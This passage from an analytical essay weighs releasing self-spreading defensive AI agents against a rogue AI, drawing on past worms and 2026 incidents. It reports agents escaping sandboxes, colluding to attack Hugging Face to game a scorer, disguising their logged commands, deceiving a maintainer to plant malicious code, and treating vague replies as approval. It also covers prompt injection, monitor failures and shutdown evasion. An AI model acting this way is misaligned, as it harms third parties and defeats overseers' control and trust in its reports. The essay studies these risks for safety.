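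One reader commented that clumsy early replicators might be useful because they would use up resources that a more dangerous successor could exploit. This is close to the reasoning behind Vermeer's digital vermin, except that nobody would have to release the replicators deliberately. The author agreed that there were some benefits but thought there must be more harmless ways to achieve them. The same reader warned against any measure that reduces the number of replicators without eliminating them all, comparing them to bacteria that survive an antibiotic and become resistant. A hunter/killer AI that removed the easiest 90% of a rogue AI's copies would leave the 10% that were best at avoiding it.

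### Agents that stay on their owners' networks

A defensive agent can most easily get the privileged position of an immune cell if the network's owner installs it. It then has an account, permission to make certain changes, and an administrator who knows what it is. It doesn't need an exploit, and other security software can recognise it.

*Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes defenders of roughly this kind, called "resilient agent legions". A legion is a large population of defensive agents spread across a network, with enough duplication to keep working if some are lost. The agents communicate directly and share methods of defence and records of what they have seen. Each carries a package that links a type of security event to the routines for dealing with it, and may update the package as it learns. The agents also differ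 from one another, so an attack that defeats one will not necessarily defeat the rest.

This resembles Wifatch's peer-to-peer network in some respects, but differs in who decides where the agents go. Li and colleagues describe a bounded and governed population, and for critical infrastructure they want engineers to design its size, composition and method of updating. They do not state that owners must consent, but their examples imply it, since nobody can engineer a power station's defences without involving the operator.

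Consent removes the legal objection and most of the risk to strangers, though an agent with permission to change a system can still break it. Agents that share lessons can also share mistakes. If one agent wrongly learns that a harmless program is an attack, it can pass that lesson to the others, and the whole legion may start blocking the program. The error then spreads like a worm even though the agents stay where they are. Varied agents might be less likely to accept the same false lesson, and an administrator could require approval before any lesson spreads, though this would be slower.

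None of these proposals has been tested. *Hephaestus* is a research agenda, and Li and colleagues propose studying legions in simulated networks before anyone relies on them. The researchers can cite more existing work on finding flaws, including the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA to help secure critical software. The challenge is an example of state support for defensive AI, but an AI that finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maintainers without entering anyone's computer.

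Legions could make it much harder for a rogue AI to spread across the networks of hospitals, banks and government departments. These organizations are also the most likely to have patched their machines already. For consumer devices, Li and colleagues suggest monitoring whole populations instead of trying to protect each device, but monitoring does not remove a rogue AI. It could still run on routers and cameras whose owners had installed no agent, and the proposals to break in are meant for those machines.

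## How far the worm cases apply to defensive AI agents

Most of the practical evidence about repairing strangers' computers comes from three worms and a handful of police operations.

| | Welchia | Wifatch | Hajime | Court-ordered removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Exploits for two Windows flaws | Mostly guessed passwords | Guessed passwords, later also exploits | The malware's own controls |
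| Owner's consent | None | None | None | Usually none in advance; in the United States a court approved instead |
| Change made | Deleted Blaster and installed a patch on some versions of Windows | Removed known malware and closed Telnet until the next reboot | Blocked four ports | Stopped or deleted one kind of malware |
| Means of stopping | Expiry date in 2004 | Signed commands, or a reboot | Signed updates from an unknown author; at first also a reboot | Officials stop sending commands |
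| Known harm | Outages and slow networks at the US Navy, Air Canada and elsewhere | No reported outage | Heavy scanning, but no reported outage | No reported outage |
| Known benefit | Patched an unknown number of machines, with little visible effect on Blaster | Kept some intruders out between reboots | Probably kept Mirai off some routers for hours at a time | Cleaned thousands of machines |

In all of these cases, somebody changed computers without the consent of most of their owners. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the changes prevented. Only Welchia's patch permanently repaired the weakness that had let the malware in.

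The cases differ more in harm than in benefit. Wifatch and Hajime spread without any known outage, so self-spreading programs do not always bring down networks. Welchia brought networks down because it pinged at full speed from inside large organisations. The cases also differ in accountability, since courts and named officials answered for the removals, while the worms' authors stayed anonymous.

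Critics of self-spreading defenders can argue from this record that such a program burdens the networks it protects, arrives late, and changes machines its design does not account for. They can also argue that nobody can reliably recall it, that outsiders cannot verify its purpose, and that an enemy may capture the channel that controls it. However, the record concerns fixed programs, and each of these problems is different for an AI agent.

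### Traffic and timing

AI agents could keep a shared list of the machines they have visited and use it to divide up the search, which Welchia's copies could not do. The agents also work more slowly than Welchia's copies did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how slowly they break into a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained the control they sought in every completed run. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The median cost was $168.

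At about four characters a token, that is about 290 megabytes of text. Sending all of it over the network to a remote model would average about 42 kilobits a second, compared with 68 for one copy of Welchia. That would take about four full-sized packets a second, while Welchia sent 93 small ones.

Agents can still overload a system in ways their operators did not plan. In early July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test overloaded an internal service, which supplied the company's agents with software, until it became unavailable, according to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events. Defensive agents would probably burden networks less than Welchia did, but nobody can calculate an agent's traffic in advance, as anyone with Welchia's code could have done for the worm.

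A late start is harder to overcome, because when two worms spread at the same speed, the one that started first keeps its lead. But an agent might at least find another way into a machine after an intruder has closed the first one. Zero Energy supports this better than the Toronto experiment did, because in Zero Energy nobody had planted a weakness for the models to find.

The defenders might also have a faster agent. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, needed a median of 42.6 hours, so its successor was about 2.8 times as fast. The counter-worm in the earlier example happened to need the same advantage to catch a rival with 1,000 machines. AISI found that recent downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government with the newest closed model could therefore have a lead over a rogue AI that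 ran on a downloadable one, but not over a rogue AI that was itself the newest model and had escaped from its developer.

Zero Energy measured the time to one goal in one small network, though, not the speed of spread. It had automatic protection software but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. A rogue AI defending the machines it had taken would be at least as active an opponent as such a team.

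### Inspecting a machine before changing it

An AI agent's clearest advantage over Welchia is that it can inspect a machine before changing it. It could find the right patch for each machine, check that the patch had installed properly and leave the owner an explanation. If the machine appeared to control medical equipment, the agent could leave it alone and alert somebody.

However, an agent that works out a new repair for each machine is harder to test. The FBI could try its command for deleting web shells on its own server first, and the judge knew what the command would do. An AI agent would have no single command to try. Testers could run the agent on 1,000 routers and count the failures, but they could not be sure what it would do to the next router, and a warrant could describe only the agent's purpose.

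One compromise would be to let the agent inspect a machine freely but choose only from repairs that people have already tested. This would keep most of the benefit, and a judge could read the list of repairs. But it would not help a camera whose manufacturer never issued a patch, and it would work only if the agent kept to the list.

### Do capable agents keep to their task?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and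 data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help other agents. Of 533 agents on the message board around the start of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined.

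The attack also rested on the agents' false assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so answers they had worked out within hours would have passed. Copies of a defensive agent could likewise share a false conclusion and break into somebody's system because of it, even though each copy could inspect the system first.

AISI had its own incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,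 and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The resulting rates, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are poor guides to future behaviour. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

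In September, AISI tested similar behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took this as approval.

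OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one simulation, in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. An employer might accept that rate from an assistant whose work somebody checks. But if an agent performed one task on each of a million routers, the same rate would mean about 630 serious incidents on other people's devices.

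Anthropic also found serious incidents to be rare. After four occurred in its own cybersecurity tests, it had its AI model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe.

The findings probably differ because the tasks do. Office tasks can usually be finished by permitted means, while hacking tests put obstacles in the agent's way and are sometimes impossible by mistake. A defensive agent trying to remove a rogue AI from a locked machine would face conditions much closer to those of the hacking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

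Several features of the tests could exaggerate the danger. OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents in AISI's July runs may have treated the people they dealt with as fictional. In the September simulation, Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that nothing was real. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A reader of Newport pointed out in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and cooperation between agents, so its behaviour was not very surprising.

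But a hunter/killer AI would share several of these features by design. It could not have filters that block hacking, because it is built to hack. It would need persistence to deal with an opponent that resists, and its copies would need to cooperate. Newport blames companies for running such systems unsupervised, and would rather have a person work interactively with a model trained in hacking. Another of his readers replied that having a person approve every request doesn't scale. The designers of Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would face the same choice between human supervision and scale.

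### Recalling the agents

OpenAI and AISI controlled the machines their agents ran on, so they could stop the agents more easily than any worm author could stop a worm. Their main difficulty was recognising that the agents needed to be stopped.

On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected activity by its agents. Staff investigated and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the outage, the company took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July with new restrictions, and on 8 July agents found another way to exchange messages. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

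AISI did better, ending every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.

If agents had spread to strangers' machines, the operators would have to send each copy a stop order. A signature would show that the order was genuine, but the copy would still have to carry it out. METR found disguised actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the recorded command differed from the one the machine had run. These were all small tests, and the disguises were aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. Still, they show that an operator could not rely on an agent's own record that it had stopped.

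AI therefore makes recall harder when each copy carries its own model. Designers could reduce the problem by putting the stop order in ordinary code that the model has no permission to change, although some of OpenAI's agents broke out of the software container meant to confine them. A stronger safeguard would be to run the model only in the defenders' data centre, where they could switch it off, as long as the copies could not connect to another model.

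### Verifying intent and keeping control

Researchers could at least read Wifatch's code to check what it did. Most of an AI agent's behaviour comes from the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read in this way, so outsiders have to predict what the agent will do from its past behaviour.

METR's investigation shows how much work that takes. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not run the main model themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

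OpenAI cooperated, and the agents had run on its own systems. A foreign government that found an American hunter/killer AI on its networks would start with much less to work with and would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

On balance, AI makes intent harder to verify, even though an agent leaves a written record of its reasoning, which Hajime did not. Newport warns that such text may sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. An operator can use the record to notice trouble, as METR did, but can't use it to prove to a suspicious outsider that an agent is safe.

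AI also gives an enemy more ways to take control. A stolen signing key would be as dangerous as it was with Wifatch. An agent also reads text on the machines it inspects, and an attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to follow (*prompt injection*). In AISI's July incident, an agent tried to plant such instructions where other AI systems might find them. A rogue AI could do the same to a hunter, without needing a key.

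OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this weakness may shrink. But a hunter would face injection attempts on every machine its opponent controlled, and the opponent could keep changing the wording. If the hunter's copies shared what they learned, one successful injection could spread to many of them.

A captured agent would also be more dangerous than a captured copy of Wifatch. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and plans safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. An enemy who took over a defensive agent of similar ability would have a tool that could break into well-defended systems and was already running inside many of them.

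### Shutting agents down at the source

A developer can stop running a model, and a cloud provider can switch off a customer's servers, without breaking into anyone's machine or releasing anything that spreads. Where shutdown at the source works, it avoids most of the problems of a self-spreading defender.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The software firm MuleSoft sells a switch that instead blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account.

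Shutdown can fail because nobody notices in time or acts on what they see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. It caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. Monitoring can also be attacked, and METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's system during a three-week exercise.

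It can also fail if the AI has taken control of the developer's systems. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure before anyone there understood what the agents were doing. A more capable AI might use such access to block a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The case for a self-spreading defender is strongest when the rogue AI runs on a downloaded model and stolen machines, as the Toronto worm did. No developer can withdraw a model that people have already copied. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

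In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence could stop a rogue AI even on stolen machines, without anyone hacking into them. Axios notes that every country with access to the chips would have to cooperate, and that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering. Licensing would not affect chips already in use without it, and the model in the Toronto worm needed only one graphics processor.

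### The emergency exception

Proponents can accept all of these objections and still argue that the comparison with Welchia is unfair. Welchia disrupted networks to fight a worm that a patch could already stop. If a rogue AI threatened millions of lives and nobody could switch it off, stopping it would justify much worse disruption, and waiting for every router owner's consent would be unwise.

This is a serious argument, and some simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let r be the probability that the emergency is what the authorities think it is, and d the amount by which releasing a hunter/killer AI would then lower the probability of catastrophe. Let q be the probability that the release itself causes a catastrophe, for instance because the hunter goes rogue or another country mistakes it for an attack. Finally, let h be the ordinary damage, such as outages, as a fraction of the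 damage a catastrophe would do. Release does more good than harm on average only if

rd > q + h

For a large enough catastrophe, h is close to zero, so the proponents are right that outages like Welchia's would no longer decide the question. But a larger catastrophe does not reduce q. If r is 80% and the hunter would lower the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, rd is 4%, and releasing the hunter would make things worse if q were above 4%. Nobody has a sound estimate of q. AISI's 29.2% is not one, because a supply-chain attack in a simulation is very different from a catastrophe.

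For the argument to succeed, several things would have to be true:

1. **The authorities have identified the attacker correctly.** In RAND's exercise, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.
2. **Safer measures have failed or would come too late.** These include shutdown at the source, disconnecting infected machines, and removal from a central system.
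3. **The hunter can win.** Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. If so, d is close to zero, and no catastrophe is large enough to justify the release.
4. **The hunter keeps to its task under pressure.** It would have to do so much more reliably than the agents in the 2026 hacking tests, and while an opponent was trying to mislead it.
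5. **The network stays usable.** In a global emergency, repair crews would need it even more than the Navy's administrators did during Welchia.
6. **People have prepared in advance.** Participants in the exercise wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, and a hunter would also need testing and an agreement about who may release it.

Building a hunter in advance is also risky, because it could leak or escape before it was needed. A 1% chance of this each year would add up to about 18% over 20 years, even if no emergency ever came. A government could lower the risk by keeping the parts separate, but it would then need longer to assemble and test them when an emergency began.

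The exception is most plausible when a rogue AI runs on a downloaded model across neglected routers and cameras, and the defenders have a better model, keep it in their own data centre and allow it to make only repairs they have tested. Breaking into the devices might well be justified then. Letting the defensive AI spread by itself would be justified only for machines that a central system could not reach and no administrator could fix in time.
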